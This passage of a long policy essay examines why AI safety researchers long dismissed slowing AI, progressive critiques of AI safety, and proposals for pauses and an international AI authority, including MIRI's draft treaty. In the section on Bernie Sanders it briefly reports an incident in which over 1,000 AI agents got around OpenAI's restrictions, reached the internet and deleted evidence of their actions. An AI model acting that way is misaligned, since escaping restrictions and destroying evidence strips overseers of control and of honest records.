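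In his March 2002 revision, Hughes conceded that belief in the Singularity rested on rational argument about measurable trends, but he kept both accusations. Elsewhere he proposed regulating AI through state agencies and international cooperation. He didn't want a ban, because he thought outlawing a technology only moves it to other countries. So More and Hughes, one of his sharpest left-wing critics, agreed that a ban would fail, and for much the same reason.

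### What a 2013 survey made of regulation and bans

Researchers close to MIRI did discuss political remedies. In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2013), Kaj Sotala of MIRI and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville collected the proposals made for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. The 2015 journal version cites more than 300 works and covers review boards that could restrict or forbid research projects, a treaty under which states would suspend research once experts agreed there was cause for concern, laws against AGI, and limits on computer hardware.

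They said they were "generally supportive of regulation" and considered it one of the most promising medium-term options. They spent several pages on the difficulties: a single country could undermine an agreement, AGI would be easier to hide than a bomb programme, companies would lobby, and developers who thought the rules silly would obey only the letter of them. But they noted that many technologies had come under international regulation, and they thought an arms race would be one of the worst possible outcomes.

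Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed bans more briefly. The environmental writer Bill McKibben had offered historical precedents, such as China giving up seafaring in the 1400s and Japan giving up firearms in the 1600s. They replied that China now has a navy and that Japan fought in the Second World War. In three sentences, they then concluded that bans were not viable, because bans had the same problems as regulation but worse, nobody had ever permanently given up a comparable general-purpose technology, and they saw no theoretical reason to expect a ban to succeed.

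They also reported, but did not answer, the writer Gwern Branwen's point that progress in computing depended on a small number of expensive chip factories, which governments could easily regulate and nobody could build in secret. Later advocates of compute monitoring started from much the same observation.

This counts heavily against the idea of a libertarian filter. A libertarian would strongly object to a treaty that lets experts suspend research, and a MIRI researcher helped put regulation on the shortlist. But Sotala and Yampolskiy judged remedies by different standards. They asked whether a ban could last permanently, although a twenty-year halt might also be worth having. They also shortlisted merging with machines, even though the route they thought best, copying human minds into computers, had no precedent.

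The difference can be defended, because governments have had centuries to give up useful technologies and have seldom done so, while nobody has seriously tried to copy a mind. The lack of a precedent is therefore stronger evidence against a ban than against copying a mind. But Sotala and Yampolskiy didn't make that argument, and a reader of their three sentences wouldn't know the question had arisen.

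### Technological determinism

*Democratising Risk*, which Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp first circulated in 2021 and revised for a book in 2024, traces such verdicts to technological determinism, the belief that people will eventually build whatever they can build. It argues that leading writers in existential risk studies, the academic field concerned with threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, rely on this belief.

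Cremer and Kemp found stronger and weaker versions of the belief that technology can't be stopped. Bostrom had conjectured that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability unless technological development effectively stops. Other scholars hold that military and economic competition forces states to build anything that gives a large strategic advantage. Many effective altruists claim only that controlling technology is too hard to be a good use of money. Cremer and Kemp said that, in practice, all of these views lead researchers to disregard the option of stopping a technology, which "unduly curtails the available mitigation options".

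Cremer and Kemp's best argument concerns differential technological development, which the field recommends instead of a ban. Governments and funders would speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, so that they arrive in the safest order. Someone would have to predict which unbuilt technologies will turn out dangerous, then adjust the pace of many connected lines of research around the world. Cremer and Kemp asked why that would be easier than a ban, and said that nobody had fully explained it.

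They also raised the possibility that the field doesn't want to stop AI. People who study existential risk are often willing to halt research in biology, such as experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but unlike those experiments, advanced AI is central to the future many of them hope for. Bostrom had defined existential catastrophe to include a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. Under that definition, permanently banning any technology that maturity requires would be an existential catastrophe.

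Effective altruists replied that the biology example supports the opposite conclusion, since people who campaign to stop some research evidently don't believe that all technology is unstoppable. They may judge that AI, with far more money behind it, is harder to stop than a few virus laboratories. Cremer and Kemp said they had yet to see a convincing case that AI is harder to stop, but the difference in money is at least the start of one.

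Cremer and Kemp's example of successful restraint is weak. The United States tried to prolong the monsoon during the Vietnam War, and a 1976 convention banned hostile uses of weather modification. Cremer and Kemp credit the convention with curtailing further research, but weather control had never worked well, so interest might have faded without a treaty.

The philosophy they blame doesn't oppose delay either. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that for a utilitarian who counts future people equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Someone who accepted this would reject a permanent ban but welcome almost any temporary one that made AI safer. If researchers with this philosophy ignored temporary halts, something else must explain why.

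Some people in the AI industry still believe in determinism, and others there criticize it. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, published an essay called "The future of AI is already written". Luke Drago attacked the essay in *Technocalvinism* and argued that people can choose which technologies to develop. He defends differential development as the alternative.

### Grace's list

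Grace wrote that people around her often discussed how to avoid speeding AI up, and that some planned for coordination later, such as when companies deploy their systems. But she knew few who were trying to slow AI down at the time, or who were willing to describe their aim that way. She also noticed that her colleagues' ambition was uneven. They had spent fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence before anyone built a bad one, yet they thought it delusional to try to persuade many people to stop.

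Some of the objections she answered came from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many rationalists read. In Grace's summary, he argued that a slowdown would mostly slow the United States and its more careful companies, so less careful developers would win. He also argued that worldwide coordination looked extremely difficult, and that campaigning for a slowdown would betray AI developers who were friends of the safety community and whose goodwill it needed.

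She had also heard people argue in conversation that delay would gain only a few years, that regulators didn't understand advanced AI, and that safety researchers needed advanced models to study. Some thought quick progress now would be smoother, and therefore safer, than a sudden jump later.

Grace then listed motives that she considered less respectable or that people might not offer as arguments. Some hoped that AI would arrive in time to save them from dying of old age. Some loved technology and hated to sound like Luddites, and some found the creation of minds too interesting to oppose. Many disliked conflict, or associated "slow down AI" with sabotage and terrorism. She agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the topic.

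Grace does not mention libertarianism in the list or anywhere else in the essay. The closest items are doubts about regulators and the habit of picturing all coordination as a world government. She answers the doubts about regulators by saying that slowing an industry takes no expertise, because badly informed rules do it by accident all the time. A libertarian ought to agree, since someone who thinks regulation stifles innovation has good reason to expect that it could slow AI. Their more natural objection would be that regulation would slow AI too much. The claim that regulation would be futile, which Grace met often, does not follow easily from libertarian politics.

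Her list may be incomplete. People seldom name their politics as a reason for a technical judgement, and they don't need to state an assumption that everyone in the conversation shares. Grace belonged to the same community, so she could have missed what an outsider would notice. She also warned that she had only one person's view of a large community and that things might be different in Washington.

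### The race argument

Grace discussed at length the fear that somebody worse would win. She described a game in which you and a rival each decide whether to build powerful AI. Whoever builds loses one unit, and if only one of you builds, the builder takes the other's ten units. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed, in which case both sides lose ten units. Your average results are as follows:

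| Your choice | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each side does best by copying its rival, so if both hold back, neither has a reason to start. With the same stakes, building is better whatever the rival does when the chance of destruction is below 45%, and holding back is better whatever the rival does when it is above 90%. Grace made these stakes up, and extinction is surely worse than losing ten times the cost of a research programme. If destruction counted as a loss of a thousand units, the 45% threshold would fall to just under 1%.

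The 90% would stay the same, because in this game a second builder adds no danger. So if you are sure that your rival will build regardless of what you do, you should build too unless doom is almost certain. That is roughly Aschenbrenner's view of China. The game doesn't refute him, but it shows that his argument depends on the rival's choice being fixed. Grace thought people assumed this without checking. She argued that everyone would lose from a catastrophe, so a rival who understood the danger would also have reason to hold back.

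Grace also built a model in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of one side's safety work benefits the other. In one case, the rival put all its effort into speed, and unaligned AI had only a 7% chance of causing doom. The other side's best choice was still to put all its effort into safety and let the rival win, because losing to a fairly safe rival was better than winning with unsafe AI. With different numbers, racing can be the better choice. Grace claimed only that it isn't obvious whether to race, and her case for that is convincing.

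Grace countered the view that restraint is unheard of by listing valuable technologies that people had slowed out of caution or on ethical grounds, often without a treaty. They included nuclear power, human cloning, genetic modification of embryos and geoengineering. US regulators prohibited human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. None of these is a general-purpose technology, so they don't meet Sotala and Yampolskiy's challenge. But they show that technologies can be delayed for decades, which is longer than Grace was asking for.

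### Politics, friendship, money or honest doubt

Doubt that AI could be slowed down is the reason with the longest record. In 2000, More argued that a ban could not work. Hughes, Sotala and Yampolskiy, and Alexander have argued the same, though the politics of this group vary widely. Grace quotes Yudkowsky as saying in 2022 that the necessary processors are everywhere, and that if the leading companies refrained, others would be able to destroy the world a few years later. These writers probably believe what they say about feasibility, since they have given the same reason for twenty years while disagreeing about government.

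But people can sincerely hold a belief they haven't examined. If Grace's account is right, her colleagues rejected a slowdown without careful thought, because they treated obstacles to alignment as challenges but obstacles to a slowdown as reasons to give up. She reports that people tended to move towards her view when she argued with them, which suggests that many of them had not thought the question through, though her friends may be unusually easy to persuade.

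There is also good evidence that friendship with AI developers influenced safety researchers, because people admitted it. Alexander made the risk to this friendship one of his main objections to slowing AI down. Grace quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who feared that a campaign for regulation would make AI researchers see safety researchers as enemies and Luddites. She also describes Yudkowsky's worry that spreading fear would alienate the leading laboratories. Some of this was strategy, since safety researchers can't make developers' models safer if no developer will listen to them. Grace rejected the idea that asking developers to slow down betrays them, arguing that they have no right to endanger everyone.

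The evidence that funding discouraged work on slowdowns is more circumstantial. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, granted OpenAI $30 million, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. This tied the funder to one of the companies that a slowdown would restrain. A researcher who wanted Open Philanthropy's money might well have chosen another subject. Cremer's post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* describes disputes over whether effective-altruist funders would turn against her and Kemp, which is evidence that people worried about money. Showing that funders turned away work on slowdowns would require rejected grant applications, and this report found none.

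Libertarian politics is a plausible explanation, since many of the people around the early Singularity Institute were libertarians. But there is no record of anyone who thought a slowdown might work and opposed it because the state should not have that power. The closest was More, who put off making that argument.

Some campaigners for a pause suspect that libertarians in the field feel entitled to interfere with developers only if catastrophe is almost certain, and so either require a very high risk before supporting action or talk themselves into extreme estimates of doom. Other members of the community disagree, saying that colleagues routinely call a 1% or 5% chance of extinction enough to justify action. AE Studio could test the campaigners' suspicion by publishing how liberty scores correlated with support for a pause, separately for researchers with high and low estimates of the risk.

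The evidence so far suggests that AI safety researchers said little about slowing AI down mainly because they doubted it was feasible, and that their friendships with developers made this doubt comfortable. An attachment to technological progress, on the left as well as the right, also mattered. Libertarianism may have shaped the culture in which these views became common, but nobody has shown that it did more than that.

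### From the pause letter to calls for a halt

In March 2023, three months after Grace's essay, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, signed the letter, as did Elon Musk and eventually more than 30,000 others. The institute had its own money, including a very large gift from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, and did not depend on Open Philanthropy.

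No leading laboratory announced a pause in response. Supporters of rapid innovation objected even to a six-month pause. Law & Liberty's *The Promise of AI* warned that slowing the adoption of technology can harm a society, and gave the Ottoman Empire's delays as an example.

Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In *Time* magazine he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, and said that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Goertzel had described him as a libertarian in 2000, but he was now proposing one of the largest uses of state power that anyone in the field had suggested. His case fits the campaigners' suspicion about near-certain doom, since few people are as pessimistic as he is. It also fits the feasibility explanation, because he had written in 2022 that restraint by the leading companies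 would only postpone disaster unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide, and in 2023 he asked for something close to that.

Others followed at different speeds. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but named no remedy. By spring 2024 most of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI. MIRI made an international halt its main demand, although one of its researchers had helped dismiss bans in 2013. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case for a halt in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

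In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further than its first letter and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The signatories included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, once Barack Obama's national security adviser.

The speed of this change is some evidence that researchers revised their judgement of what was possible more than their political values, which rarely shift much in eighteen months. ChatGPT, released three weeks before Grace's essay, had drawn the attention of politicians and the public, and polls showed that many people were worried. Supporting a pause also became less socially risky for researchers once thousands of people had signed a letter. The field grew quickly, so newcomers account for part of the change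 too, but no survey of alignment researchers on the question before 2023 allows a comparison.

People still disagreed about slowing AI down after discussing it openly. Grace thanked Aschenbrenner, among others, for discussing or encouraging her essay. Eighteen months later he published his argument that the United States should build superintelligence first.

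## What did progressive critics of AI safety leave out, and what did they add?

The 2023 pause letter cited a 2021 paper, usually called "Stochastic Parrots", whose four authors then publicly rejected the letter. "Stochastic Parrots" had warned that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, repeat the prejudices in their training data and mislead people with fluent text. Two of the four, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had led Google's ethical AI team together.

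In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Mitchell said the letter's priorities benefited supporters of the Future of Life Institute. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she added, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

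At a 2023 event, transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru said the authors worried about synthetic text polluting the information people rely on, companies exploiting or displacing workers, and officials using AI against refugees or arresting people whom face recognition had misidentified. She wanted companies to disclose their training data and get people's consent before using their work, and she thought the agencies that already regulate ordinary corporations could enforce this.

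None of these measures conflicts with a pause, which might even have given regulators time to write them. But Gebru judged the letter largely by its sponsors. She said that Elon Musk signed it and announced his own AI company the next day. Musk had incorporated the company about two weeks before the letter appeared and announced it that July, which fits her suspicion just as well. Mitchell did criticize the pause itself, saying that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". Otherwise, in their public comments, Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors dismissed the moratorium along with the risk it was meant to address, without asking whether it might also reduce the harms they cared about.

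### Harm from AI that works as intended

Progressive critics start from who controls AI and whom it harms. Gebru cited Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's outputs, one of whom said he had lost his family because of five months of the work. Software that an employer buys to push down wages may do exactly what the employer wants. Alignment research would not help these workers, because the developers' and employers' goals are the problem.

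In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) frames this as the question "safety for whom?" Wang recalls Kamala Harris, then US vice president, asking an international AI safety summit whether it was not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with explicit deepfakes.

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, argues in *The AGI Mythology* that companies promise AGI to attract investment and excuse the harm they cause now. For example, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has defended the climate harm from data centres by saying that AI has the best chance of solving climate change. In the institute's view, warnings of extinction also help the companies, because such warnings make flawed products seem all-powerful and encourage a race with China. It says these warnings also narrow the policy debate to whether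 AI should go faster or slower.

This criticism has some merit. Gebru pointed out that OpenAI asked the US Congress for regulation, but when the European Union proposed some, the company said it might have to leave the EU. Vague talk of danger can make a company look both powerful and responsible without costing it anything. But a binding halt would cost it a great deal, and OpenAI's president has put millions into a network that opposes much milder rules. The size of a risk also doesn't depend on who profits from talking about it. Insurers profit from fear of floods, but that doesn't make floods any less likely.

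The AI Now Institute argues that AGI is not close by citing an early 2025 survey in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce it. Models have advanced a lot since then. Even at the time, doubt that one method would lead to AGI was a weak reason to ignore what would happen if another did.

### AlgorithmWatch's reasons

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, gave a fuller argument. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously but reject AGI as the sole focus. They object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. A longtermist can multiply a 1% chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people, and the product will outweigh any violation of human rights today.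 The 1% comes from expert opinion about something that has never happened, not from a measured frequency.

This is a serious objection to setting every priority by one calculation. But more than eight billion people are alive now, so someone who gives no weight to future generations still has reason to prevent extinction. Governments also prepare for nuclear war, although nobody can measure how often nuclear wars happen.

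Loi and colleagues also argue that longtermist priorities threaten no company's profits. They reason that profits continue if AI stays under control, and no longer matter if it doesn't, because everyone is dead. Alignment research, which AI companies themselves pay for, may not threaten profits, but a moratorium would, because it would stop companies from developing the products they hope to sell.

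Loi and colleagues accuse longtermists of technological determinism, as Cremer and Kemp did, and say that society could make a political choice to avoid AGI. But one of their examples is Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which calls for a halt, and someone who believed that AGI was inevitable would have no reason to call for one. AlgorithmWatch's own programme consists of assessing AI's effects on fundamental rights, testing chatbots' answers about elections, and investigating data centres, discrimination and the conditions of workers who train AI. None of this is designed to avoid AGI, and Loi and colleagues don't examine how anyone would make the choice to avoid it.

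The critics' more useful contribution is describing a route to catastrophe that safety researchers could miss. Human rights violations may weaken democracy. That would make it harder for countries to cooperate, leaving them unable to deal with a threat to everyone. Loi and colleagues concede that this needs empirical research. If they are right, rules that hold companies to account now would also reduce the risk of extinction later.

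### The TESCREAL critique

Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, proposed a historical explanation for the drive to build AGI. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, says on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* that these ideas descend from Anglo-American eugenics. It says that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people building AGI, who use the language of safety to evade accountability.

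Part of the history is sound. Bostrom did take part in the Extropian movement, and prominent early transhumanists were eugenicists. If a movement inherited the habit of ranking people by intelligence, its members might well overlook harm to people they rank low. But the bundle also includes people who want opposite things. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary of *The TESCREAL Bundle*, lists Marc Andreessen among the influential figures, and Torres gives Yudkowsky as the best example of a "doomer". The two men disagree completely about halting AI development, so knowing that both belong to the bundle doesn't help anyone judge whether a halt is a good idea.

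Apart from their historical argument, Gebru and Torres argue that no tests could establish that a system meant to do anything is safe. Engineers test a product against its intended use, and such a system has no defined use. They urge researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, Gebru favoured small models built by local organisations, such as groups working on languages that large companies neglect.

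A developer could answer that it can test a general system for particular dangers, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, without listing every use. Those tests can find some hazards, but passing them doesn't show that the system has no others. So Gebru and Torres have a considered reason, independent of their account of AGI's intellectual origins, to doubt that alignment research and testing could ever make AGI safe.

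Gebru and Torres also reach a conclusion close to MIRI's, that nobody should build a system if nobody can establish that it is safe. MIRI wants governments to enforce this, whereas Gebru and Torres appeal to researchers and practitioners. Mitchell joined Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) in arguing that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as their goal. People who reject AGI as a goal could support a moratorium on it without believing that it threatens human extinction.

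### Two communities

Critics have also studied how the safety community produces its beliefs. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors describe it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They examined four ways the community maintains these: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student may read *Superintelligence* in a campus club, find a career through the same network, and then work at an AI company while reading safety papers on the community's forums. The people who influence how she understands the problem would then also help decide what counts as good work on it.

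A filter could operate this way, but any successful field trains newcomers and rewards work it values. AI safety is unusual mainly because it has done much of this outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that this freed researchers from academia's drawbacks but perhaps deprived them of some of its strengths.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often safety and ethics researchers write together. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 45% of the selected papers contained only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and fewer than 10% both. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. Judging by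 the figures they give for each field, random pairing would have produced about 51%.

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but that doesn't fit their definitions. If someone who had written only on safety wrote a paper with someone who had written only on ethics, the paper would count towards both records, and at least one of them would no longer be exclusive. Collaborations between the two sides must therefore involve authors with mixed records, who make up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned these authors to the side they leaned towards.

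The method also exaggerates the separation. Two researchers who have each written two papers, one of them jointly, share half their record, so they will tend to get the same label even if their other interests differ. The gap is smaller when measured by chains of up to five co-authorships, which connect 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled at random. The best-connected 5% of authors account for 88% of the shortest paths between the fields, and Roytburg and Miller warn that contact therefore depends on a few people. That share is still 86% with shuffled labels, so the dependence is mostly a feature of the whole network. The two sides seem to write together less than chance would predict, but Roytburg and Miller's word "schism" is too strong when half of the regular authors have a mixed record.

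### What each community publishes

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, compared research on AI safety with research on AI ethics. They had a language model classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and found 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Part of the gap follows from Silva and Oduro's definitions, because they counted most work on social bias as ethics and didn't count catastrophic risk as harm to people. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, discuss a simpler definition of safety research as any work to prevent or reduce harm from AI, but argue that it conflicts with how people in the field talk.

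The counts are also relevant to the complaint that concern about extinction draws attention away from present harms. Safety rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Ethics stayed between 5% and 7% overall, and the yearly number of ethics papers almost quadrupled. Safety may have crowded out some ethics work at conferences on machine learning and language processing, where the ethics share was down to 4.2% in 2025. The figures don't cover politicians' attention or donors' money, which many progressive critics have in mind.

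Silva and Oduro also point to papers showing that safety measures can themselves do harm. Filters for toxic language and some alignment training have disadvantaged racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers who found this framed and published it as ethics work. A safety researcher evaluating such a filter needs to consider these harms, but she might never see the evidence if she reads only safety papers.

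### Antitrust, public ownership, worker bargaining and liability

Progressives have proposed several remedies that would change who has power over AI. Antitrust law could break up dominant companies or block their mergers. Public ownership could put models and data centres under democratic control. Workers could bargain over how employers use AI, and liability law could make developers pay for the damage they cause.

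Few conference papers on either side deal with such remedies. Silva and Oduro classified 21 of the 2,182 safety papers, about 1%, under policy and governance. Of the 4,226 ethics papers, 58, or about 1.4%, were mainly about labour, while roughly two thirds dealt with fairness or privacy. The ethics community, which accuses safety researchers of ignoring workers, has itself published little about them at these conferences. These counts are only a rough guide, because lawyers and economists mostly publish elsewhere and the study had no separate categories for antitrust, public ownership or liability.

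The safety community has produced work on all four, though with different aims. In 2021 Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, who worked on catastrophic risk, studied whether competition law would prevent AI companies from cooperating on safety. They examined antitrust as a possible obstacle to a remedy, whereas progressives propose it as a remedy. Safety researchers have a reason to be wary of breaking up companies, since more competitors might speed up the race. A progressive could reply that the largest companies are already racing, with more money than smaller ones would have. Researchers could study this disagreement, for instance by comparing how much companies in more and less concentrated industries spend on safety.

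On public ownership, progressive critics and AI safety researchers overlap mostly in worrying about who gains from AI. The Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal from researchers at Oxford, would have companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI, but it would not change who owns them. Aschenbrenner's government-led project would give the state much more control, but its purpose is to stay ahead of China. Progressives want public ownership to give the public a say in what companies build, and neither proposal does that.

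In a 2020 study of worker bargaining, Belfield also argued that AI researchers had won concessions from their employers because their skills were scarce and they shared a culture. Staff with that much power could refuse to build a dangerous system. The data workers Gebru describes are far easier to replace, so their unions would probably have to rely on law or public pressure.

Progressives favour liability as a remedy for ordinary injuries, but safety researchers have done the most to develop it for catastrophes, a risk that many progressives dismiss. No one could sue after an extinction, so the threat of a lawsuit can't deter a company from risking one. In 2024 the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that when AI causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a disaster, courts should award extra damages to reflect the disaster that didn't happen. Developers would also have to carry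 insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check the developers' models.

These examples show that safety researchers listed the four remedies, but not that funders or leading researchers took them as seriously as alignment. There are only a handful of papers on the remedies, compared with hundreds on interpretability, the study of models' inner workings. Some of this neglect may be justified, because a publicly owned laboratory could lose control of a model just as a private one could, and breaking up a company doesn't make its models safer. But these objections show only that the remedies might not be enough, and safety researchers don't usually abandon a technical method because it solves only part of the problem.

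### The left and superintelligence

By 2024, some on the left had begun to support laws against catastrophic risks from AI. That year the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged California's governor to sign SB 1047, a bill aimed at AI that could cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage, but he vetoed it.

In September 2026 the socialist magazine Jacobin published Leigh Phillips's essay *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, which challenges the left's sceptics. They often call warnings about AI "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps to sell it. The essay accepts that companies exaggerate but argues that the dangers are real. Phillips wants organised labour and state regulation to confront these dangers together, and objects to fellow leftists who dismiss AI whistleblowers as "tech bros".

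Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a stronger remedy. His *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which more than 1,000 AI agents got around the company's restrictions, reached the internet and deleted evidence of what they had done. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Walker, 2026), published the same day, quotes his warning against leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Three weeks later, Sanders introduced a bill with Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, 2026). According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place.

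Sanders makes the same complaint about corporate power as Gebru and the AI Now Institute, but it leads him to a remedy much like MIRI's. So a progressive commitment doesn't by itself rule out a moratorium. The critics of 2023 lacked a belief in the danger, and Sanders cites new evidence of it.

The politics had changed as well. In 2023 the best-known call for a pause came from an institute with money from Musk's foundation, but by 2026 a progressive could support a pause as a way to restrain men like Musk. Restrictions on AI were also popular. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres in November, and that about two thirds of Americans in a Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. People who had discounted the danger because of who was warning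 about it would have found it easier to accept once the warning came from Sanders. His conversion alone can't show how much was due to the evidence and how much to the change in who supported a pause.

Sanders told the Senate on 1 December that AI was a "national emergency". But a US law would bind only developers within the US government's reach, and Sanders had written in September that a superintelligence beyond human control would be "humanity's problem".

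## Why do libertarians and security strategists both reject a world authority over AI?

Advocates of an international AI authority want rules that apply to developers in every country. The authority would inspect data centres, verify that governments keep their promises and restrict what developers may train. Libertarians reject the idea because they expect the authority to become too strong for anyone to remove, while security strategists reject it because they expect it to be too weak to stop China.

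### From OpenAI's suggestion to MIRI's draft

In May 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate, for superintelligence. Any project above a set level of capability or computing power would answer to a body that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict the release of systems. The body would supervise the building of superintelligence rather than prevent it. The founders thought that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

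UN Secretary-General António Guterres expressed support for a similar agency that year. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) said that few people had worked out the details, and offered a draft treaty modelled partly on the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. The UN has since set up a scientific panel and a discussion forum, but neither can inspect or restrict anything.

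MIRI's technical governance team went much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the United States and China lead a coalition through an executive council, which other powers could later join. The coalition would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so the agreement would forbid anyone to train its equal by the same methods. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could hold more than about half a million dollars' worth of advanced chips outside monitored facilities.

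The draft would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues call "normally a bad idea". They estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then reach it without telling anyone. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. During the halt, which might last decades, the coalition would use diplomacy and sanctions against countries that broke the rules or stayed outside, and could escalate to disrupting their projects.

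Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up useful AI, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and lose the United States its lead. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable, and because a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. They also say the political will does not yet exist, and suggest starting with transparency measures. But *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out a gap in the case for a treaty. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, on which Scher and colleagues build their draft treaty, argues at length that superintelligence would be deadly, but gives much less argument that a treaty is the best way to prevent it or that governments must sign one now. Scher and colleagues compare their draft with several rival plans, mostly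 in a paragraph or two each.

### Thiel's one-world state

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, was one of the Singularity Institute's main early donors. He has since become the best-known critic of the kind of remedy its successor now recommends. He has argued in interviews, essays and a 2025 lecture series in San Francisco that fear of catastrophe could lead people to accept a one-world state. In the biblical terms he uses, Armageddon is the destruction of the world, and the Antichrist is a ruler or system that takes it over by promising peace and safety.

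Thiel told the Hoover Institution in October 2024 that two old novels about the Antichrist never explain why anyone would submit to him. He thinks the weapons people have had since 1945 provide an explanation, because they are terrible enough to make people accept total control in order to survive. He cites Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some inventions could let small groups destroy civilisation unless governments police everyone very effectively. Thiel said a government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere" to stop people from programming dangerous AI.

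A world state would have no rival to check it, and its subjects would have nowhere to go. Thiel contrasted this with California, whose residents can move to Texas if they dislike its tax rates. He compared a world state to "East Germany with no escape".

Thiel implies that such a state would be permanent but doesn't argue the point in detail. The libertarian economist Bryan Caplan did in a 2008 essay, "The Totalitarian Threat". He observed that totalitarian governments have softened or collapsed partly because their people and officials could see richer, freer countries, and partly because new leaders abandoned their predecessors' policies. People under a world government would have no other country to compare it with, and better technology might help its rulers detect dissent and choose loyal successors. If Caplan is right, people might never recover from a bad world government, whereas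 they can repeal a bad national law or flee from it.

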